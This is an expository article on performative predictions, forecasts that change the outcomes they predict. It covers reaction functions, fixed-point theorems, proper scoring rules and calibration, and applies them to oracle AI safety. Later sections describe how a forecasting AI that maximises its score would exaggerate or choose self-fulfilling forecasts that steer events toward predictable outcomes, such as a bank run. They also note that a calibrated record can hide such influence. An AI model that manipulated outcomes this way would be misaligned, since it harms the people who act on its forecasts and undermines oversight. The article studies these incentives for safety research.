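# Predictions that change what they predict: self-consistent answers from AI systems, and anti-inductive tasks

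## How a forecast can change its own outcome

When people read a forecast and act on it, the forecast becomes one of the causes of what happens next. A warning of heavy traffic sends some drivers onto another road, and a poll that puts one candidate far ahead may keep some of her voters at home. Machine learning researchers call a prediction that influences its own outcome a performative prediction. Unlike astronomers, people who forecast bank failures, elections or epidemics cannot ignore this effect. Neither can the builders of AI systems that answer questions about the future, because people will read the answers and may act on them.

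*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money at once. Banks lend out most of what they take in, so even a healthy one can fail this way. Readers consider the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw. Most leave their money where it is if the newspaper prints a low probability, but if it prints a high one, more of them go to the bank, the queue alarms people who never saw the article, and a run becomes more likely than it would have been without the story. The system therefore cannot work out the probability of a run before choosing what to report, because the probability depends on the report.

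### The reaction function

Suppose a newspaper announces that an event has probability p, and that after the announcement the event has probability f(p). The function f, which gives f(p) for every p the newspaper might print, is called the reaction function. It combines everything that determines how the announcement affects the event, such as how many people read the newspaper, how much they trust it, and how much cash the bank holds. If the forecaster is unsure about any of this, f(p) is an average over the possibilities. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the people who asked for the forecast don't know f but that the forecaster does, which is a generous assumption about the forecaster. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, instead assumes that the forecaster doesn't know f and can only publish predictions and watch what happens.

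A prediction is self-fulfilling when announcing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating when announcing it makes the event less likely. Applying these definitions requires the probability of the event when nobody announces anything, which f does not include. For probability forecasts, the slope of f is often more useful. In the bank example, f rises, since a higher printed probability makes a run more likely and a low one that calms depositors helps keep the bank open. With traffic warnings, f falls, since a higher announced probability makes the predicted event less likely.

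Suppose that a jam on a bridge has a probability of 80% if the radio station makes no forecast, and that the reaction function is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, because a higher forecast diverts more drivers. If the station announces the 80% it believes, enough drivers stay away to lower the probability to 0.8 − 0.48 = 32%, so the forecast is far too high. If the station foresees this and announces 32% instead, fewer drivers stay away and the probability is about 61%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because f(0.5) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

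A forecast of this sort satisfies f(p) = p, which makes it a self-consistent answer, or a fixed point of f. Here the fixed point is 50%. The probability of a jam was 80% before anyone spoke, but that figure no longer applies. The term "self-fulfilling" can be confusing because Oesterheld and colleagues use it to mean a fixed point, and the bridge has a fixed point even though every warning about it is self-defeating in the ordinary sense.

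Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as a standard of honesty. If the gap between the forecast p and the resulting probability f(p) can be of any size, a reader who sees "20%" learns nothing about how likely the event now is. If the gap is zero or small, the reader can plan on the number. The researchers do not claim that self-consistency is all one could want from a forecaster. In their bank example, the reaction function has three self-consistent answers, at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three are equally honest, but the depositors would surely care which one was given.

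### Where the idea comes from

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) told a parable about the Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency sends depositors rushing to withdraw their money, and which collapses by the end of the next day. Merton started from a remark by his colleague W. I. Thomas that situations people define as real have real consequences. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy more narrowly than people now use the phrase: a false belief about a situation leads to behaviour that makes the belief come true. He added that whoever spread the rumour can then cite the bank's collapse as proof that they were right all along. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from its imitations, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) used a broader term, the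 "Oedipus effect", for any influence of a theory, expectation or prediction on the event it describes. He chose the name because the oracle's prediction started the chain of events that ended with Oedipus killing his father. Popper was interested in how this effect weakens evidence. If a psychoanalyst's expectations shape what a patient says, then a patient who says what the theory predicts is poor support for the theory.

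### Influence, error and motive

Merton's definition combines a prediction's influence with its falsehood, but the two are better kept separate. The radio station that announces 50% influences the traffic even though its prediction is correct. Merton's own example of something predictions don't affect is Halley's comet, and an astronomer can miscalculate its return without influencing anything. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011), a survey of the sociological research, finds the requirement of falsehood awkward for another reason, which is that there is often no fact beforehand that could make the belief false. If police attack an unruly crowd because they believe it is violent, and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was violent at the start. Biggs therefore refers to beliefs that are false or arbitrary, and relies on a counterfactual test, which in this case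 is whether the crowd would have gone home if the police had believed otherwise and held back. In terms of the reaction function, the test is whether f changes when p does.

It is also easy to slide from influence to motive. A publisher who has bet against the bank's shares has a reason to print a high number. The system in the example has no stake in the bank, and depositors who read its forecast withdraw their money all the same. The problem of self-consistent answers needs only the influence. It arises for a forecaster who makes no mistakes and does not care what happens to the bank, which is what makes it a problem about forecasting rather than about bad forecasters. (Whether a motive can creep in through the way one rewards the forecaster is a separate question, and the answer turns out to be yes.)

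Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved in a self-fulfilling prophecy mistakenly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. For example, a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted, teaches that pupil better, and attributes the good marks to the gift. Driving on the left in Britain is not a self-fulfilling prophecy in this sense, because every driver knows that the only reason to keep left is that the others do. Self-consistency doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. A forecaster who solves f(p) = p understands how the forecast influences the outcome, and the readers may understand it too. Keeping left therefore seems a good model of a self-consistent answer whose influence everybody understands and which nobody has reason to abandon.

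Misunderstanding is common in practice, though, because a forecast's influence leaves little trace. A bank that fails after a forecast of failure looks the same whether the forecast caused the collapse or only predicted it. The surest way to tell the difference is to change what people believe while keeping the facts the same, which is hard to do with a bank. Biggs describes the classic version of this experiment, in which experimenters pick pupils at random, tell the teacher that these pupils have unusual promise, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the year.

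### Scoring a forecaster

To get honest forecasts, whether from a person or from a machine, one usually pays for accuracy. A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of a forecast and an outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest expected score can do no better than to report what he or she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. A standard example is the quadratic score,

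S(p, i) = 2p_i − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n²),

where p_1 to p_n are the announced probabilities of the n possible outcomes and i is the outcome that occurred. The first term goes up with the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The sum of squares is a charge for confidence, and it stops people from announcing 100% every time.

Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. The forecast has no effect on the rain. Reporting 70% gives a sum of squares of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the score is 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. The same arithmetic for some other reports:

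| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it is dry | Expected score at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Exaggeration and excess caution both lower the expected score, whatever the forecaster believes. If the forecaster's true beliefs are q_1 to q_n and the reported probabilities are p_1 to p_n, the expected quadratic score is the sum of the q_i² minus the sum of the (p_i − q_i)². The first sum depends only on the beliefs, so the report cannot change it. The second is a penalty for the distance between report and belief, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

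The argument assumes that q stays fixed while the forecaster chooses p. This is true for rain. For the bank, q is f(p), so the first sum changes with the report, and reporting honestly may no longer be the best strategy.

All of this also applies to AI systems. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is the usual training loss of large language models with the sign reversed. When the training text is fixed in advance, the model's predictions cannot alter it, just as a weather forecast cannot alter the rain. But if developers train a system on events that happened after people had read its forecasts, those forecasts can influence the data it is trained on.

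### Calibration

A scoring rule grades one forecast at a time, whereas calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. A calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

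If every forecast in a long record is self-consistent, meaning that f(p) = p, then about 70% of the events announced at 70% will happen, so the record will be calibrated. But a record can also be calibrated when its forecasts are not self-consistent. Suppose the radio station announces a 50% chance of a jam on each of two bridges every day, and the broadcast leaves one with a 30% chance and the other with a 70% chance. Over the year, jams will follow about half of these forecasts, so the record will look calibrated even though neither bridge ever got a self-consistent forecast. Checking each bridge separately would reveal the error.

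No check of this kind can reveal whether the forecasts influenced the outcomes. Perdomo observes that a forecaster who shapes events to match the forecasts can look from the outside like a very good forecaster who has no influence on them. If a newspaper gave each of many banks a 90% chance of a run, and nine in ten of them had one, the newspaper would have an excellent record even though it might have caused most of the runs.

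### Why it matters for AI

AI researchers took up this old problem because of a proposal to make powerful AI systems safe by building them as oracles, which only answer questions and take no other action in the world. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A very capable system that pursues goals of its own could do great damage if the goals are wrong, and giving it the right ones has proved hard. A system that makes forecasts and leaves the acting to people could be safer and still very useful. Its advocates never thought this would be simple. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found that even an AI restricted to answering questions raises considerable difficulties, and examined various methods of controlling one.

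Engineers can in principle close every channel between an oracle and the world except its answers, which someone must receive for the oracle to be useful. People ask about the bank so that they can decide what to do with their money. Often they want a forecast precisely because it can influence the outcome. Perdomo gives the example of a system that predicts heart disease from a patient's age and smoking history. The prediction affects the treatment and the patient's habits, and therefore the chance of the disease. The hospital hopes that a high forecast will lead to changes that lower the risk. Restricting a system to answers limits how it can affect the world, but it does not make the effect small.

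So an oracle that makes forecasts about people must look for an answer that is still right after they have heard it, and such an answer may not always exist. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because the public reacts to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied with proofs that self-consistent forecasts exist under certain conditions. Where there are several, as with the bank, something in the system's training or design has to determine which one the paper prints. It is also unclear how valuable a self-consistent forecast is, since it can correctly predict a bad outcome that it helped to cause. A system that recommends options faces a similar problem, because hearing a recommendation can change what people do and therefore how good the option is. For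 some tasks, looking for a stable answer may be futile. Tasks are called anti-inductive when using or publishing a pattern destroys it. For example, if enough traders learn that a share always rises on Fridays, they buy on Thursday and the pattern disappears. How much of forecasting is anti-inductive is an open question.

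## When there is no self-consistent answer, one, or several

Oskar Morgenstern spent part of the 1920s at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was forecasting American business from the movements of three curves. In a book published in Austria in 1928, he dismissed the curves because he thought an economy was too complex to repeat such patterns. He also argued that any forecast, however good the curves, would fail if enough people believed it, because firms would act on it and change the conditions the forecaster had assumed. If the forecaster allows for this and publishes a corrected number, people will react to that number too, and it will need correcting in turn.

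Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's escape from Professor Moriarty. Holmes is on a train to Dover. If he expects Moriarty to be waiting there, he should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out and wait at the earlier station, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. Either man can always reason one step beyond the other.

The bridge with the reaction function f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p produces the same regress. A radio station that first announces 80% and keeps correcting its last mistake will then announce 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and be wrong every time. It could have avoided this by solving f(p) = p and announcing 50% at the start.

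Two papers from 1954 turned this observation into a general reply to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the market for a single commodity. Suppliers base their decisions about what to bring to market partly on the price they expect, which a public forecast can change. The actual price p therefore depends on the published price P, written p = R(P), and Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether some published price satisfies P = R(P). Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both papers show that a correct public forecast exists if the quantities have upper and lower limits and the functions connecting them are continuous, meaning that they have no jumps. Grunberg and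 Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is making a correct private forecast, since publication adds no further obstacle in principle.

This result shows that a self-consistent answer exists, but it doesn't show whether repeated correction will reach one, or which one. Suppose the drivers react more strongly, so that f(p) = 1 − p. The self-consistent answer is 50%, but a station that starts by announcing 80% gets 20%, then announces 20% and gets 80%, and alternates between the two forever. The philosopher Roger Buck took the result to mean that the regress eventually settles down, which Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called a tempting mistake.

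### The crossing argument

For an event that either happens or doesn't, a graph shows the proof. The graph of f lies in a square, with the announced probability p along the bottom and the resulting probability f(p) up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two probabilities are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no probability is above 1. A graph without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p.

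In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must be 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Because this argument uses nothing about the shape of f except its continuity, it doesn't show where f(p) = p or how many such points there are.

If the graph of f falls from left to right, it crosses the diagonal exactly once, because the diagonal rises. So a self-defeating forecast, Morgenstern's main worry, has exactly one self-consistent answer however strongly people react, as long as their reaction has no jumps. Only a rising graph, which describes a self-fulfilling forecast, can cross the diagonal more than once.

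Palacio-Vera finds a related division in a model where many people each choose between two actions. He calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. People in the model also revise their expectations after each mistake. If the group contains enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and trusts the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast is possible even where no correct private one is. The forecast then coordinates people who would otherwise have nothing definite to follow.

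### More than two outcomes

Many questions have more than two possible answers. A bank might survive on its own, fail, or merge with a competitor. A forecast then consists of three probabilities that add up to 100%, which can be pictured as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each outcome. The reaction function moves each point in the triangle to a point in the same triangle. If the function is continuous, it leaves at least one point where it was. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which replaces the diagonal-crossing argument used for two outcomes. The same holds for any finite number of outcomes, with a higher-dimensional version of the triangle.

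The theorem depends on the shape of the set as well as on continuity. Rotating a flat ring by ninety degrees is continuous but moves every point of the ring, because the only point that would stay in place, the center, is in the hole. The set of all probability forecasts has no hole, because any mixture of two forecasts is also a forecast. So when the number of outcomes is finite, continuity is the only premise left to check.

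### When there is only one

There is exactly one self-consistent answer if, for some fixed number L below 1, changing the forecast by any amount changes the resulting probabilities by at most L times that amount. For an event with two outcomes, this means that the slope of f never exceeds L in size. On the bridge, L is 0.6, since raising the forecast by ten points changes the chance of a jam by six. If f had two different fixed points, they would be exactly as far apart after applying f as before, which contradicts the condition. This result is part of Banach's fixed-point theorem and applies with any number of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues say that such a world dampens the influence of the forecast.

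The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The stronger reaction f(p) = 1 − p violates it and still has only one fixed point, as every falling reaction without jumps does. When f rises, though, a slope below 1 is the natural condition to check, because there can't be two self-consistent answers if each extra point in the forecast adds less than a point to the chance of a bank run.

### Thresholds and jumps

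Real reactions do sometimes jump. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster announces the probability of a large number of infections. Officials order social distancing if the announced probability is above 1/2, and otherwise they do nothing. In this simplified world, there are many infections if the officials do nothing and few if they act. The reaction function is therefore

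f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p > 1/2.

Suppose officials act only if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%. Acting prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. A forecast of 30% therefore leads to an outbreak, while a forecast of 70% leads the officials to prevent it. Every possible forecast misses the resulting probability by at least 50 percentage points. Boeken and colleagues call situations where a forecaster cannot be right a "prophet's dilemma." They propose forecasting the outbreak separately for each decision the officials might take.

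The forecaster may not know the officials' threshold so precisely. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%. From the forecaster's point of view, f then has no jump. It falls in a straight line from 1 at 45% to 0 at 55% and crosses the diagonal at 50%, which is a self-consistent answer. But if the forecast is 51%, the chance that the officials do nothing is only 40%, so a one-point error in the forecast produces an eleven-point gap between the forecast and the resulting probability. A narrower range makes f steeper, and the forecaster then has to hit the fixed point more exactly for the announcement to be useful. Any range, however narrow, makes f continuous and so guarantees a self-consistent answer, but in practice a very steep f is about as bad as a jump.

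Randomising the forecast is another way to cope with jumps. Perdomo proves that if outcomes stay within fixed limits, then however people react to the forecast, some randomising forecaster will pass a chosen collection of calibration tests to within a small error. In the Covid case, a forecaster could toss a coin and announce either 50%, which leads to many infections, or 50.1%, which prevents them. Large outbreaks will follow about half of these announcements, so the record will look calibrated to anyone who rounds the forecasts to whole percentages. Neither forecast is self-consistent, though. Once the coin has landed, a forecaster who knows the officials' rule knows whether a large outbreak will follow, but still announces a probability of about 50%.

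Correct forecasts can also fail to exist in models that economists built for other purposes. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question from one market to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This weakens the conclusion that publication adds no difficulty. Assuming continuity seemed harmless for one commodity, but a forecaster cannot assume that a correct prediction exists for a whole economy.

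### The quarrel over Brouwer

In 1982 the philosophy journal *Inquiry* published criticism of Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon could not assume continuous variables, since an election result is a whole number of votes. He also doubted that mathematics alone can establish facts about the world, even about what is possible. And he thought the proof unnecessary, because pollsters had already published election forecasts that turned out to be right. A companion article, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), argues similarly that what Simon needed to show was sociological rather than mathematical. It also objects to treating people's reactions to social knowledge as a marginal nuisance for social science, as though it were strange that people read what others write about them. Simon replied in the same issue and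 returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). Barrow (1998) raised the continuity objection again in *In short*, a letter to *Times Higher Education*, insisting that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete systems such as choices.

Aubert and Barrow are right that a function on whole numbers can map every number to a number other than itself. In a large election, though, this barely matters to the forecaster. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, a pollster announces how many of them will vote for a certain candidate, and adding one vote to the announcement never changes the actual count by more than three votes. The actual count minus the announced count is at least zero when the pollster announces 0 and at most zero when the pollster announces 10,000. This difference changes by at most four each time the announcement rises by one. So there must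 be two consecutive announcements where the difference goes from zero or above to zero or below, and at least one of those announcements is wrong by no more than two votes.

The objection is much stronger when one person or committee makes the decision. A single official who acts above a known threshold is a discrete system in Barrow's sense, and there is no crowd to smooth out the jump. Whether a correct answer exists also depends on the form of the answer. Suppose voters rally to whichever candidate the pollsters expect to lose. If the pollster may only name the winner, no correct answer exists, because naming either candidate makes the other win. If the pollster may announce a vote share and the reaction is f(p) = 0.75 − 0.5p, the correct answer is an exact tie, which tells people very little about who will win. Similarly, the only forecast of Holmes's destination that neither he nor Moriarty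 could exploit would give probabilities. Forecasts of probabilities or shares have fixed points more often than yes-or-no answers do, partly because they can be less informative.

Morgenstern had argued that correct public forecasts were impossible in principle. To refute him, Simon needed only one coherent model in which people react to a forecast and the forecast is still right, so Aubert's complaint about establishing facts by mathematics seems misplaced. Aubert has a point, though, when it comes to whether any actual electorate or market resembles the model, because the evidence for continuity has to come from studying people. The successful polls that he cited as making the proof redundant are also evidence against Morgenstern, although a poll that hardly anyone reacted to would prove little about forecasts that people do react to.

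### Knowing the reaction

A self-consistent answer helps only a forecaster who can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model to calculate one, including the equation for how far the suppliers will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief produces a different correct forecast. In the bridge example, suppose only half as many drivers respond to the radio as the station thinks. The true reaction function is then f(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p, and the self-consistent answer is about 62%. The station still assumes the full response, so it announces 50%, and the actual chance of a jam is 65%.

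The drivers' trust in the station may also depend on how its earlier forecasts turned out. A station that gets a few forecasts right gains listeners, which makes the reaction stronger, so the number that was self-consistent last year is wrong now. Palacio-Vera also describes the economist Rothschild's 1964 extension of the theory to agricultural markets. If the public forecasts are perfect and the market satisfies certain stability conditions, the price swings less and less until it reaches equilibrium. If the forecasts are imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium. A very capable AI system might estimate people's reactions far better than a radio station can, which would weaken the practical objection. But the system would need to predict how people will respond to it, and that is one of the hardest things to learn from records made before it existed.

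### A bank with three honest forecasts

Morgenstern worried about forecasts that defeat themselves, but W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor at the forecasting service Morgenstern had criticised, worried about a forecast that might fulfil itself. Dominquez, in *Forecasting the Depression*, relates the story, which the economist James Tobin heard from Crum. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant at the Harvard Economic Service noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw nothing in the state of business to justify such a forecast, and he feared that a pessimistic forecast from such an influential service could itself do damage. If he was right about the service's influence, the state of business did not determine which forecast would come true, since either an optimistic or a pessimistic one might have proved correct if the service had issued it.

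Oesterheld and colleagues' example of the bank makes this precise. Their reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

where p is the chance of a run that the newspaper prints. The product of the three brackets is the difference between forecast and result, up to the factor of 1.5. It is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these are the self-consistent answers. Between 10% and 60%, a run is somewhat less likely than the newspaper says, and between 60% and 90% it is somewhat more likely.

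Suppose the newspaper rewards its AI system with the quadratic score. A self-consistent forecast p then has an expected score of p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 for a forecast of 10%, 0.52 for 60%, and 0.82 for 90%. The last column of the table gives the slope of f, which is how many percentage points the probability of a run rises for each percentage point added to the forecast.

| Printed chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected quadratic score | Slope of f |
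|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | about 1.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The bank will probably survive after a forecast of 10% and probably collapse after one of 90%. The two forecasts get the same expected score, so the reward gives the system no reason to prefer the bank's survival. The forecast of 60% scores worse because the outcome remains more uncertain.

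This is an instance of a general result in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent answer that lies between two others has a lower expected score than at least one of them. This is because the expected score for honest forecasts is a convex function, which curves upwards like a bowl, so its value between two points is below the higher of its values at those points. With two possible outcomes, the self-consistent answer with the highest expected score is therefore always the one that gives the lowest or the highest probability.

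The tie between 10% and 90% comes from the symmetry of the example, and a small change would break it. If the lowest self-consistent answer were 15% instead of 10%, its expected score would be 0.0225 + 0.7225 = 0.745, below the 0.82 for 90%. A system that chose among self-consistent answers by expected score would then print 90%, and the bank would probably fail because its failure was easier to predict than its survival.

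The newspaper also has more than the three fixed points to choose from. If it prints 40%, the chance of a run becomes 35.5%, which many readers would consider accurate enough. In this example, no forecast between 10% and 90% is off by more than 5.4 points. A newspaper that tolerated errors of six points could print any number in that range, and so choose almost any level of danger for the bank, without anyone having grounds to call the forecast inaccurate.

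### What AI safety researchers conclude

This is bad news for people who hoped that an oracle would be safe because it only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, argued in a 2019 forum post that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. The equation f(p) = p requires only that a forecast match what follows it, however good or bad the outcome is for anyone. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, also from 2019, the staff of a company that builds an all-purpose prediction machine gradually realise that its predictions may bring about what they predict.

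*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post by Rubi and Johannes, explains why training a system for accuracy doesn't determine which answer it will give. Suppose developers train an oracle on historical data, which contain no cases where the oracle's own forecasts affected events. The oracle might learn to predict what will happen once people have read its answer, or what would happen if nobody read it. If it accounts for its influence and there are several self-consistent answers, it might report the first one it finds or search for the one with the highest expected score. All these policies fit the training data equally well, and the difference between them only shows up when people start relying on the oracle.

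Rubi and Johannes illustrate this with an oracle that has two self-consistent answers, one giving outcome A an 80% chance and the other giving it 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score reports 80%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.68, against 0.58 for 30%. An oracle that just reports its honest probabilities has no reason to favour either answer, so something else has to decide between them. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect training to produce honest reporting, because it is the simpler policy. Both policies have to calculate the probabilities, but maximising the score takes a further calculation that makes no difference during training. An honest oracle would not favour predictable outcomes, but the bank's fate would still depend on how the system happened to search for answers.

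The worry about predictable outcomes becomes more serious as an oracle gains influence. Rubi and Johannes argue that because life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones where all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. To bring about anything close to this, an oracle would need far more influence than a newspaper column, and people would have to keep acting on its forecasts while things got worse. Rubi and Johannes also point out that if an oracle predicts that people will do something and that it will turn out badly for them, they will usually decide not to do it, which makes the prediction wrong. So self-consistent predictions should tend to look good to the people who receive them. But this doesn't hold when people don't see how their actions lead to the bad outcome, or when each of them has good reason to act in a way that hurts them all. In a bank run,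 for example, a depositor who reads that a run is 90% likely is sensible to withdraw, even though the depositors as a group would do better to leave their money in the bank.

The system could be made to choose the self-consistent answer that is best for people, for example by adding 0.1 to its reward whenever the bank survives. The scoring rule would remain strictly proper in the ordinary sense, because a forecast that doesn't affect the event can't affect the bonus either. The two forecasts that tied would now have different expected rewards, 0.91 for 10% and 0.83 for 90%. This works for one bank, where everybody agrees which outcome is better. But the system is now rewarded for what happens as well as for accuracy, and someone has to specify that reward correctly. Rubi and Johannes object that choosing the better answer in general raises the same problem of specifying good goals that people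 had hoped to avoid by building an oracle. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally prefer a system that does not consider how to influence the world at all.

### Is a single answer safer?

All of these dangers involve a choice, so one might expect them to disappear with only one self-consistent answer. A reader of the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* objected to calling every fixed point a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is correct, but the sun doesn't rise because people expect it to. One of the researchers behind the post agreed that the usual sense of the term might require at least two fixed points, and added that a situation with only one is probably safer. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise suggest that people could restrict a system that reports fixed points to questions with only one fixed point,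 and a desirable one.

A unique self-consistent answer isn't necessarily desirable. Suppose that a run on another bank has a 50% chance if no newspaper publishes a forecast, and that the reaction function is f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5p. Its slope is 0.5, so the condition for uniqueness holds, and the only self-consistent answer is 90%. The system can't have chosen this answer for its predictability, because there was no alternative, but printing it raises the chance of a run from 50% to 90%. Uniqueness makes the system safer by preventing it from choosing a bad outcome over a good one, but publishing the only self-consistent answer can still be worse than publishing nothing. The newspaper would need at least a rough idea of the reaction function to tell beforehand whether publishing would make a run more likely.

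## Why rewarding accuracy does not produce self-consistent answers

The bank with the reaction function f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5p has only one self-consistent answer, a 90% chance of a run. If the newspaper rewards its AI system with the quadratic score, printing 90% has an expected score of 0.82. Printing 100% raises the chance of a run to 95%, which gives a higher expected score of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90. So a system that maximises its expected score will print 100%, even though its own estimate of the chance of a run is then 95% and it could have honestly answered 90%.

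Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast "performatively optimal" if it has the highest expected score, taking into account its own effect on the outcome. They prove that such a forecast is usually not self-consistent, because the forecaster can raise its score both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict. If the forecaster moves slightly away from a self-consistent forecast, it can usually gain more score from the added predictability than it loses from the reduced accuracy.

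### Accuracy against predictability

Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and a higher forecast attracts more backers. The reaction function is f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7), so raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the campaign's chance by two. The only self-consistent answer is 70%.

In the table, predictability is the sum of the squared true probabilities, and the penalty is the sum of the squared gaps between the reported and true probabilities. The expected quadratic score is predictability minus the penalty, and here the report changes both.

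| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Predictability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.0% | 0.565 | 0.013 | 0.552 |
| 70% | 70.0% | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.591 | 0.006 | 0.585 |
| 80% | 72.0% | 0.597 | 0.013 | 0.584 |
| 100% | 76.0% | 0.635 | 0.115 | 0.520 |

The highest-scoring report is about 76.7%, which gives the campaign about a 71.3% chance of success. It scores only slightly higher than the honest report, 0.585 against 0.580, but any report between 70% and about 83% scores higher than the honest one.

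To find the best report, consider what happens when the forecaster raises p slightly. Someone who has announced p gets 4p − 2 more if the event happens than if it doesn't. For a 70% forecast, this difference is 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80. Raising p makes the event more likely at the rate f′(p), the slope of f, and this is worth (4p − 2)f′(p). Raising p also changes the penalty for inaccuracy, at a cost of 4(p − f(p)). Together,

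d/dp S(p, f(p)) = (4p − 2)f′(p) − 4(p − f(p)).

For the campaign, this equals 0.2(4p − 2) − 4(0.8p − 0.56) = 1.84 − 2.4p, which is zero at p = 0.767. At the honest answer of 0.70, the second term is zero because the report is exactly right, while the first term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A small exaggeration above 0.70 therefore raises the expected score, because the penalty for inaccuracy is still close to zero.

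The difference of 4p − 2 gives the forecaster a stake in the event. A forecaster who has announced 70% scores higher if the campaign succeeds, even without owning shares in it. A reward for accuracy alone can therefore give a forecaster a motive to favor one outcome.

When a forecast defeats itself, the same stake leads to understatement. Suppose the reaction function for a bridge is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, so the honest forecast of a jam is 56.25%. The best report under the quadratic score is about 54.5%, which keeps more drivers on the road and raises the chance of a jam to 57.3%. The earlier bridge, with f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, is an exception. Its honest forecast is 50%, where 4p − 2 is zero, so the forecaster has no stake in the jam and the honest report scores best.

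### Why other scoring rules don't solve it

No strictly proper rule gives every honest forecast the same expected score, so none removes the forecaster's reason to prefer predictable outcomes. Let G(p) be the expected score of announcing p when p is true. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on a theorem by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, which describes every proper rule by the graph of its G. Announcing p selects the line that touches the graph at p, and the expected score is the height of that line at the true probability. For honesty to be strictly best, each line must lie below the graph everywhere except where it touches, so the graph has to curve upwards. If G were flat, every report would select the same line, and the forecaster could announce anything without changing its expected score. The curvature that makes honesty strictly best therefore also gives some honest forecasts higher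 expected scores than others.

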